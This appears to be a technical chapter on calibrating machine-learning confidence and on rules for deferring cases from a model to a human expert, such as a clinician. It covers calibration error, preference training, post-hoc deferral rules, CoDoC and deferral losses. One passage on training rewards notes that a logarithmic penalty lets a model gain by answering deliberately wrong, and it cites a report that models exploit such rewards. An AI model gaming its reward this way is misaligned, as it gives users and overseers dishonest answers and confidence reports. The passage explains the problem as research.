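Small neural networks from the early 2000s were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no questions, but Guo and colleagues found that the much deeper networks of 2017 were not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer network. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy.

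The likely cause is the training loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Once a network gets almost every training picture right, it can still reduce the loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. It then also gives too high a probability to its wrong answers on new pictures. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them was getting worse. This damages calibration but not necessarily ranking, since a network can inflate all its confidences without changing their order.

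Model size is no longer a good guide to calibration, at least for base language models, which are trained only to predict the next token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size.

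One proposed explanation for calibration in base models is that training removes miscalibration that is easy to correct. If a base model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would lower its training loss. The model can learn this correction only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before generating them. It usually can't do this with step-by-step reasoning, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't generated yet. Base models that reasoned through school arithmetic problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

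### Training on human preferences

A base model usually becomes an assistant by learning first from example answers and then from people's preferences between pairs of answers, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model. The version trained only on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through DPO clearly was not. Learning from examples uses the same kind of loss as the original training, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. DPO rewards the model for favouring the preferred answer and has no such penalty.

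Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the combined effect of these stages on 22,267 factual questions. They compared five base models with their finished assistants and counted errors made with at least 95% confidence, based on token probabilities. Such errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the assistants. For Qwen3-8B, their number rose from 50 to 1,768, and the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.400. Conversational formatting explains only part of the increase. In a separate test on three models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common when the assistants received the same bare prompts as the base models.

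The assistant was much worse calibrated than the base model, but token probability could still rank its answers. In the counts for Qwen3-8B, 26% of the assistant's answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong, compared with 3% for the base model. Below 95% confidence, 78% of the assistant's answers were wrong. Knowing only which side of 95% an answer fell on would give an AUROC of about 0.74. A budget threshold could therefore still work on this model, but a cost threshold taken straight from the formula would keep far too many errors.

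Agreement between samples performed worse. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same invented answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the assistants. The researchers describe this sampling only for the confident errors, so the drop in AUROC may be smaller across all errors.

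Assistants also state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

### Inputs unlike the training data

A shift in the data can harm both ranking and calibration. In the comparison by Damani and colleagues, a separate model trained to predict correctness was the best calibrated of the four signals on HotpotQA. On the six other datasets, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The AUROC of token probability fell further, from 0.72 to 0.60, although nobody had trained it as a confidence signal.

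A signal's usefulness also depends on what it measures. Doku studied a film recommendation system whose confidence depended on how many ratings it had. This worked well for new users and new films, where the main problem was a lack of ratings. It failed when the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones. Accuracy should rise with the confidence threshold, but it fell three times, as often as with random abstention. The system was confident about users with hundreds of old ratings even if their taste had changed. Signals based on disagreement between several models or on how recent the ratings were reduced the number of drops to one or two.

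In the clinic, the equivalent is a new camera that makes healthy eyes look slightly different. The network may be wrong more often on the new photographs but just as confident, while a doctor may hardly notice the change. This is one reason to compare the model with the person directly.

### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity can raise or lower a model's confidence. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the two effects with 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. The study tested 16 signals on five language models.

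When a question has several right answers, a model can look unsure even if it isn't. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two correct answers. A model that has learned both might give each a probability of 50%, and a 75% threshold would defer the question even though either answer is right. Signals based on agreement between samples have the same problem, because the samples would be split between the two answers.

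On vague questions, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, often more than in their ordinary wrong answers. The study counted these answers as errors because the right response was to ask.

The researchers scored each signal by how much of the gap between random and ideal rejection it closed, from 0 for random to 1 for ideal:

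| Signal | Single-answer questions | Several right answers | Single-answer and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On average, all 16 signals ranked answers less accurately when a question was ambiguous, either because it had several right answers or because it was vague. For two of the five models, though, some signals did slightly better on questions with several right answers. Ranking also got worse in a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Calibration must get worse too, because confidence is too low on questions with several right answers and too high on vague ones.

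No single adjustment to the threshold will fix both of these opposite errors. A separate estimate of whether the question is ambiguous may help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding this information improved error prediction for every model and signal tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on trivia questions.

### Wrong answers that repeat

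In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that vary between samples from errors that repeat. They counted an error as repeated if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the AUROC of several signals for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
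| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on these errors because it measures only disagreement, and here the answers all agree. The declines for the other signals are more informative because they don't follow from the definition of a repeated error. Calibration also fails if the designer treats agreement as a probability, since 16 matching wrong answers would be assigned a probability of 1 of being correct.

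Tan and colleagues found that, across nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, agreement will fail to detect a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

A second model helps because the errors it repeats tend to differ from the first model's. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This is less overlap than one might expect from the image networks in an earlier section, which made similar mistakes, but the figure counts only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer every time.

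### Unequal errors across groups

A trigger can work well on average and still make results worse for some people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets where networks tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

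On all five datasets, average accuracy on the kept cases rose with the confidence threshold, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or even fell. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the most confident half of cases raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. In CelebA, where the network had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, because the network's more confident predictions for that group were more likely to be wrong.

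The same threshold can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another. Suppose each answer's score is the network's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong, with 0 meaning the network is completely unsure. One group's scores form a bell curve centred on 1 and another's form a bell curve centred on −0.25, each with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then 84% in the first group and 40% in the second. If the network keeps only cases with scores at least 1 away from zero, accuracy rises to 96% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric shapes, whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether it starts above or below 50%.

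In CelebA, confidence failed to rank answers correctly within the group. In MultiNLI, it still ranked the worst group's answers correctly, but the same threshold left that group with many more errors than the others, so the failure is closer to one of calibration. In either case, AUROC and ECE for the whole dataset can look good while unreviewed errors are concentrated in one group.

Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained networks to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. The groups then started with similar accuracies, and raising the threshold helped all of them. This training requires a group label for each training example, which a clinic may not have.

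### Guessing instead of declining

Language models can also decline to answer. A model's guessing rate is how often it guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

Most benchmarks encourage models to guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that they give "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

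The guessing rate measures a model's behavior and is only weak evidence about its internal signal. A model that guesses often may still give its guesses low token probabilities, which a threshold would catch. The signal may also be poor for the answers given by a model that rarely guesses. The rate doesn't count needless refusals either, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. To choose a trigger, a designer still needs the signal's AUROC and ECE.

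### Correcting confidence after training

**Temperature scaling** divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. The retinal photograph from the first section had scores of 2, 1, 1.5, 0 and −1, and a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence from 0.46 to 0.34. The designer picks the temperature that gives the right answers in a held-out set the highest probabilities overall. On CIFAR-100, this cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the original ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out set.

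Temperature scaling never changes the model's answer to a case. On yes-or-no questions, it also keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve ranking. With more options, it can change the order, for better or worse. In an earlier example, one case had two answers tied at 0.5, and another had one answer at 0.6 and four at 0.1. A temperature of 2 leaves the first case's confidence at 0.5 but cuts the second's from 0.6 to 0.38, so the first now ranks higher.

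A single temperature also can't correct biases that point in different directions. The text classifier Khan and Misri tested needed a separate correction for each type of question, and a group whose errors are unusually confident would need its own.

**Recalibration on local data** addresses a change of setting. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases come from the same source as the cases the model will face. A clinic with a new camera should therefore fit the temperature on its own graded photographs. About 300 photographs with confidence near 75% would be enough to estimate the true accuracy at that confidence to within 5 percentage points. The clinic would have to recalibrate whenever its patients or equipment changed.

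Local data can correct the model's average confidence without showing which cases have become harder. If the network fails on photographs from the new camera but its confidence doesn't drop on them, lowering all its confidence scores will also defer photographs from the old camera that it would have graded correctly. Doku similarly argues that, for the film ratings, changing the threshold doesn't help when the signal tracks the wrong kind of uncertainty.

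### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence during training. Damani and colleagues had their model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and used the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward works out as

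$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if its stated confidence is 60% and 0.20 if it is 100%. Under the usual reward for correctness alone, the average would be 0.60 either way.

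If the reward used a logarithmic penalty instead, a model could earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer than an honest one. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of such rewards and reports that models exploit them on practical datasets.

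On HotpotQA, the Brier reward cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% under the usual reward. Unlike temperature scaling, the Brier reward improved ranking as well as calibration.

Other methods target the damage from preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% with an extra round of training. Huang and colleagues changed DPO to limit how far it can push one answer above another, which removed up to 35% of the confident errors that standard DPO produced but still left roughly 1,560.

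All of these methods require training the model, which a clinic using a provider's service usually can't do. The gains also shrink on unfamiliar questions. On the six other sets, the model trained with the Brier reward kept its AUROC of 0.68, but its ECE was 0.21. A designer could still use its confidence for a budget threshold there, but would need to recalibrate it before applying Chow's formula.

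## When the person is better on the cases the model doubts

Deferring a model's least confident cases to a person can lower accuracy even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and ranks its errors well, because neither property depends on how well the person does. The trigger also relies on a third premise, that the person's advantage over the model grows as the model's confidence falls. Jitkrittum and colleagues started from the best possible deferral rule and worked out when a trigger needs no information about the second party.

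### The optimal rule

Let $p(x)$ be the model's true chance of being right on case $x$, and $s(x)$ the person's. Let $c$ be how bad a handover is compared with a mistake, so $c$ is 0.25 if four handovers are as bad as one mistake. A deferral rule sets $r(x)$ to 1 to hand the case to the person and to 0 to leave it with the model.

A case that the model keeps has an expected loss of $1-p(x)$. Handing it over replaces this with $1-s(x)+c$, a change of $p(x)-s(x)+c$. The average loss over all cases is therefore

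$$R = E\bigl[1-p(x)\bigr] + E\bigl[r(x)\,\bigl(p(x)-s(x)+c\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term is the model's error rate when it keeps everything, which is the same for every deferral rule. The second term is smallest if the rule hands over exactly those cases where the inner bracket is negative, which means

$$\text{defer when}\quad s(x)-p(x) > c$$

This is the earlier cost formula, except that the person's accuracy can vary from case to case. If the person has a 90% chance of being right, the model has a 70% chance and a handover costs 0.05, deferring saves the equivalent of 0.15 mistakes per case on average. A wrong decision about whether to defer loses the difference between the person's advantage and the handover cost, so it matters little when the two are close. With several possible experts, each case should go to whoever has the lowest sum of error rate and cost.

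When the person has a fixed amount of time, the best rule is to hand over the cases where the person's advantage over the model is largest until that time runs out. This requires only ranking the cases by that advantage.

### When confidence gives the same order

A trigger with accurate confidences defers the cases with the lowest $p(x)$ first, while the optimal rule defers those with the lowest $p(x)-s(x)$ first. By the lemma mentioned earlier, the two rules have the same deferral curve if these quantities put all cases in the same order. At a deferral rate of 20%, for example, each rule defers the first 20% of cases in its order. If the orders match, both rules defer the same cases and have the same combined accuracy, and this holds at every other rate.

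If the person is equally accurate on every case, even at only 80%, the orders always match, because subtracting the same number from every $p(x)$ doesn't change their order.

The invented photographs from the first section also meet the condition on average, because the doctor's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's:

| Photographs, from least to most confident | Model right | Doctor right | Doctor's advantage |
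|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 55.0% | 80.0% | 25.0 points |
| Next 100 | 75.0% | 87.0% | 12.0 points |
| Next 300 | 92.7% | 90.7% | −2.0 points |
| Last 500 | 98.4% | 96.2% | −2.2 points |

A clinic can produce the same table for its own model by having a doctor grade a sample of photographs from across the model's whole range of confidence. Grading only the photographs with the lowest confidence would show whether handing those to the doctor helps, but not whether handing over others would help more.

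If the doctor's errors were unrelated to the model's confidence, the doctor would be equally accurate in every row, and no rule that uses confidence alone could beat a threshold. Steyvers and colleagues found that a network's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another network's, so this condition may be more likely to hold for a person than for a second network. However, the rows are averages. When the model is equally confident about two photographs, one can still be much easier for a doctor than the other, and a confidence trigger treats them alike.

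### A trigger that defers the wrong half

Suppose the cases fall into two groups of equal size. The model is right on 60% of group A and 80% of group B, and its confidence matches these figures exactly. The person is right on 55% of group A and 98% of group B. Group A might be blurred photographs that nobody can read well, and group B might be photographs with a smudge that can mislead the model but rarely misleads a doctor.

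| Who decides | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 70.0% |
| Person decides group A, as the trigger recommends | 67.5% |
| Person decides a random half | 73.25% |
| Person decides group B | 79.0% |
| Person decides everything | 76.5% |

The trigger does worse than both random deferral and no deferral. The person is 5 points less accurate than the model in group A and 18 points more accurate in group B, so the optimal rule is to hand over only group B, as long as the penalty for each handover is less than 0.18 mistakes. Recalibrating the model wouldn't help, because its confidence is already accurate.

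A trigger can also pick the right cases to defer without improving accuracy. *System Switch* (2026) paired fast decision models with slower models that could take over their least certain decisions in a game. When the base version of Laya made the fast decisions, deferring the least confident 30% to a reasoning model raised accuracy on one set of questions from 0.56 to 0.75. The reasoning model alone scored 0.69, but the results are too uncertain to show that the combination was better. When a fast model trained for the game deferred to a weaker one, deferring by confidence still did better than deferring at random, but no deferral rate did better than the fast model alone. If the person is worse than the model on every kind of case, deferring lowers accuracy, and choosing the cases well only reduces the loss.

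### Specialists, noisy labels and a shifted mix of classes

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three conditions under which a confidence trigger can perform much worse than the optimal rule, and they test each condition with a pair of image classifiers.

The first is a second party who is good at only some of the cases. The experiment used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, 119 of them kinds of dog. A small network trained on all the classes could defer to a larger one trained on every dog photograph but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, the larger network was a generalist, and deferring on low confidence was highly competitive with rules that took the larger network into account. When it was 4% or 2%, confidence fell behind because it sent photographs of other things to a dog specialist. The trained rules improved on confidence most at low deferral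 rates, where each deferral matters more.

Checking the specialist's own confidence does not reliably solve the problem. It requires running the specialist on every case, which deferral is meant to avoid, and the dog network could be highly confident about photographs that contained no dog.

Noisy labels can also make some cases hard for everyone. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then trained an 8-layer and a 14-layer network. The smaller network had low confidence on images from those classes, so the trigger deferred them, but the larger network did equally poorly on them. Trained rules learned to keep images with extremely low confidence on the smaller network and defer others instead. They also did better than the confidence trigger on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs, with a noise rate of 60%. The clinic's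 equivalent would be photographs too blurred for either the model or the doctor to read.

The last experiment changed the mix of classes between training and use. In the training data, 50 or 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes had 500 images each and the rest had 50. The test set had equal numbers from every class, so classes that were rare in training became as common as the rest. A 56-layer network handled these classes better than an 8-layer one, so the benefit of a handover depended on the class, and a trained rule learned to defer the rare ones. Without this imbalance, the trained rules gained little or nothing over confidence-based deferral.

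The second party in all of these experiments was a model, so the results show how a trigger can fail but not how often it fails with people. Doctors specialise too, and some photographs are unreadable to anyone. But a network that has seen 2% of the photographs outside its speciality is much more specialised than most doctors, who have some general training, so the loss from ignoring a doctor's speciality could be smaller.

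### Post-hoc rules

The optimal rule depends on how likely the person is to be right, which must be known before the person sees the case. Post-hoc rules estimate this from past cases. They can estimate the person's and the model's accuracies separately or estimate the difference directly.

**Comparing two estimates.** Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), use the rule

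$$\text{defer when}\quad 1-\hat p(x) \ge \hat e(x) + c$$

Here $\hat p(x)$ is the model's confidence and $\hat e(x)$ is an estimate of the person's chance of error on that case. If $\hat e(x)$ is the same for every case, the rule is an ordinary confidence threshold. Raghu and colleagues make the same comparison in their triage score, but they train the predictors separately and leave out the handover cost. Narasimhan and colleagues instead get both estimates from one network with an extra output for the expert's error.

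Suppose the model's confidence is 70% on each of two photographs, and the penalty for a handover is 0.05. If the doctor's estimated error rate is 10% on the first and 40% on the second, the rule defers only the first. The model's estimated error of 0.30 is higher than the doctor's error plus the penalty on the first photograph (0.15), but lower on the second (0.45). A clinic can change the penalty without retraining anything. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that the extra loss compared with the best possible rule is limited by the average errors in the two estimates. Inaccurate confidence estimates therefore still harm this rule, even if the estimate of the person's error is excellent.

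**Predicting the difference.** The alternative is to train a small model to predict the person's advantage. Each past case gets a target number that depends on who was right:

| Model | Person | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Training minimises the squared gap between the prediction $g(x)$ and the target. The best prediction under squared error is the average target among similar cases, which equals $s(x)-p(x)$. If the doctor was right and the model wrong on 12 of 100 similar photographs, and the model was right and the doctor wrong on 4, the average is 0.08. The rule defers such photographs to the doctor if the penalty for a handover is less than 0.08 mistakes.

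This method suits human experts because it needs only their recorded answers and the correct answers. Another version tested by Jitkrittum and colleagues predicts the second model's top probability and subtracts the first model's, but a doctor who only writes down a grade provides no such probability.

The small model had two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. Its inputs were the first model's entropy, ten highest probabilities and predicted class. Training took a few minutes but used 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Running a second network on that many images is easy, but a clinic would need a doctor's grade and a reliable diagnosis for every photograph.

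Narasimhan and colleagues tested a third approach, which freezes the model's scores for the ordinary answers and trains only a score for "defer". It did better than comparing two estimates on an artificial task with two groups of points, because the simple classifier could not estimate its own accuracy well. Comparing the estimates did slightly better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

In those image tests, the expert was again a network that specialised in some of the classes. A confidence threshold did much worse than both post-hoc methods when it deferred a large share of cases, because the expert was close to guessing on many of them. When the expert had trained on all classes, both post-hoc methods matched the threshold or did only slightly better.

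### How post-hoc rules fail

A post-hoc rule can learn accidental patterns in the past cases it is trained on. Jitkrittum and colleagues found this when they also trained the dog specialist on 8% of the other photographs. The specialist then had some skill on most classes, which made its advantage harder to predict. The rule trained on the difference severely overfitted, doing well on its training cases but not on new ones, even though it used a small network.

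Wundram and Baumgartner suspected a similar problem with one of their learned methods for retinal photographs, in which a separately trained deferral stage appeared to have picked up an unwanted shortcut for deciding what to defer. That method did not learn from doctors' answers, but a rule that does could make the same kind of mistake.

The person's errors may also be impossible to predict from the case. Suppose a doctor misreads 10% of photographs through momentary lapses unrelated to the image. The best estimate of the doctor's error is then 10% for every photograph, and comparing the model's estimated error with it gives an ordinary confidence threshold.

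Some errors can be predicted from the photograph but not from the information the rule receives. For example, a doctor may struggle with photographs from one camera, but a rule that receives only the model's probabilities can learn this only if the camera also affects those probabilities. Giving the rule the photograph could help, but this requires a larger model, which needs more data and can overfit more easily.

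A second party's uneven accuracy does not guarantee that a post-hoc deferral rule will help. If the second party is a model whose probabilities are exactly right, predicting its confidence means estimating how clear-cut the case is. A good first model has already estimated that, so a post-hoc rule is unlikely to improve on the first model's estimate without new data.

Newer experiments suggest that no simple post-hoc rule is reliable in every setting. Soen and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-100 and on MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The experts were also networks. With clean data and a generalist expert, all the methods performed about equally. With a specialist on skin images, the confidence trigger did extremely badly, while the rule that predicts the difference did well, although its results varied between training runs. With a specialist on tissue images, that rule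 failed badly, perhaps because of overfitting. The researchers' own method, which trains a scorer to distinguish cases that suit the model from cases that suit the expert, was more consistent.

### CoDoC: learning from clinicians' records

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow, is a post-hoc rule built on real clinicians' decisions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's disease score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It doesn't use the medical image or change the AI, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product.

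CoDoC learns which ranges of the score to defer. It balances sensitivity, the share of diseased patients who get a positive result, against specificity, the share of healthy patients who get a negative one. For a score $z$ that the AI would call healthy, deferring helps if the clinician catches a disease and hurts if the clinician raises a false alarm. With a weight of $\lambda$ on sensitivity, the clinician's advantage is

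$$A(z) = \lambda\,u(z) - (1-\lambda)\,v(z)$$

where $u(z)$ is the share of all diseased patients who have that score and whose disease the clinician catches. Likewise, $v(z)$ is the share of all healthy patients who have that score and whom the clinician wrongly flags. For scores that the AI would call diseased, the gain is the false alarms that the clinician removes, and the loss is the disease that the clinician misses. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive.

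Suppose the records contain 100 women with breast cancer and 10,000 without. In a range of scores that the AI classifies as healthy, the clinicians caught 3 cancers and wrongly flagged 40 healthy women. With equal weights, the clinicians' advantage is 0.5 × 3% − 0.5 × 0.4%, or 1.3%, so CoDoC would defer cases in that range to them.

With few diseased patients in the records, many ranges of scores can look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts across neighbouring scores before looking for the points where the advantage changes sign. An earlier method searched directly for the cut-offs that worked best on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of records, but that smoothing did better on a US mammography dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

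*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) gives an example in which CoDoC leaves cases with very low or very high scores to the AI and sends those in between to a clinician. An ordinary trigger would also defer the middle cases, but CoDoC uses the clinicians' record to set the bounds of that range, and it can leave those cases with the AI if clinicians do no better on them.

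The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for some of the tests. UK breast screening uses double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 72.6%, 91.8% | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
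| US mammograms, with a different AI | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% |

The result for double reading is the most useful for a screening service, because CoDoC slightly raised both sensitivity and specificity while cutting human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The researchers reported a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about a fifth. With a single reader, CoDoC found more cancers than the AI alone, but its specificity was 2.1 points lower, which means about 21 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers treated a drop of up to five points as acceptable in their test.

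The tuberculosis test is the clearest check of the third premise. It compared five commercial AI systems with a group of three radiologists on 23,954 people screened in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five outperformed the radiologists overall. CoDoC still raised specificity for three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points without meaningfully reducing sensitivity, so the radiologists must have been better in some range of those systems' scores. CoDoC did not improve on the two strongest systems.

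Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule could have helped those two by letting CoDoC choose up to ten separate score ranges and tune them on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, the result was barely better than the AI alone, so more records or a different threshold would have made little difference. A rule that also used the image might still have found cases where the radiologists were better, because the experiment only tested rules based on the score.

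CoDoC also adapted to a US screening centre whose patients the AI had not seen in training. After tuning on cases from that centre, it raised specificity by 3.2 points over the human readers with 55% fewer readings. Tuning on only 40 local cases still gave some benefit. In the UK data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity, specificity or both of every reader whose decisions it had not learned from, so it did not need a separate rule for each person.

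Using only the score works less well for some patients. The AI had much lower specificity than the readers for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's mammograms even though it did not know their ages, which recovered much of the loss, but it still did worse than the readers for this group. Presumably, it left some older women's mammograms to the AI because the AI did well on younger women with the same scores.

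All of these results combine an AI's scores with decisions clinicians had already made while reading the full range of cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil point out that nobody ran CoDoC in a working clinic.

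## How trained deferrers learn when to hand over

Post-hoc rules leave the model unchanged. Most research on trained deferrers instead trains the model and the deferral rule together, so that both can adapt to the person. Training minimizes a single number, and the natural choice is the share of cases that the model and person get wrong as a team.

### The deferral objective

Let $h(x)$ be the model's answer to case $x$, $m$ the person's answer and $y$ the correct one. As before, $r(x)$ is 1 for a handover and 0 otherwise. The objective is

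$$L(h,r) = E\bigl[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the model keeps three photographs and gets one wrong, and a doctor gets both of the other two right, the loss is 1/5. A handover cost can be added to the second term.

Neural networks learn by following the slope of a loss, and this loss has no useful slope. A small change to a weight usually changes no answers, so the loss stays the same until an answer flips. Ordinary classification has the same difficulty, but deferral makes it worse. Without deferral, if a straight boundary can classify every example correctly, finding one is a routine calculation. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a case where one straight boundary for the classifier and another for the deferral rule would together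 make no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which would mean that a huge family of problems thought to be hard are easy.

An exact solver can still handle the straight-boundary problem on datasets of moderate size. For larger datasets, researchers train the model to minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

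### From a weighted average to an extra class

In the 2017 design by Madras and colleagues, the rule outputs a probability of deferring, $\pi$, and the loss on each case is a weighted average of the model's loss and the person's:

$$(1-\pi)\,\ell_{\text{model}} + \pi\,\ell_{\text{person}}$$

If the model's loss on a photograph is 0.5, the doctor's is 0.1 and the deferral probability $\pi$ is 0.3, the average loss is 0.38. Training can lower it by raising $\pi$. The doctor's loss is fixed, so training can change only the model and the deferral rule. Once trained, the system defers when $\pi$ is above 0.5.

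Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that minimising this average need not produce the best rule. They proposed treating "defer" as one more class. The network gets an extra output, and softmax turns all the scores into probabilities $q$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\perp}$$

where $q_y$ is the probability given to the correct answer and $q_\perp$ the probability given to "defer". The first term is the usual classification loss. The second appears only when the person was right.

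Suppose a patient needs a specialist, and the network gives 0.5 to "specialist", 0.2 to "no specialist" and 0.3 to "defer". The table gives the loss and the direction in which training pushes each score.

| Doctor's answer | Loss | "Specialist" | "No specialist" | "Defer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −ln 0.5 − ln 0.3 = 1.90 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

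When the doctor is right, the loss function adds an extra term, which training reduces by raising the score for "defer". When the doctor is wrong, training lowers that score and raises the score for the correct answer.

Over many similar photographs, these pushes balance at

$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+s} \qquad q_\perp = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of answer $k$ and $s$ is the doctor's chance of being right. If 70% of such patients need a specialist and the doctor is right 90% of the time, the outputs settle at 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" is the highest, as it should be, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. Dividing everything by the same $1+s$ never changes which option comes first.

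### Estimating the person's accuracy

The decision to defer needs only the highest output, but a clinic may also want the estimate of $s$. The best rule compares the doctor's advantage with the cost of a handover, and that cost can change from week to week. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$s = \frac{q_\perp}{1-q_\perp}$$

An output of 0.47 correctly gives about 0.9. But an output of 0.6 gives 1.5, which is impossible for a probability, and the softmax function doesn't keep $q_\perp$ below 0.5.

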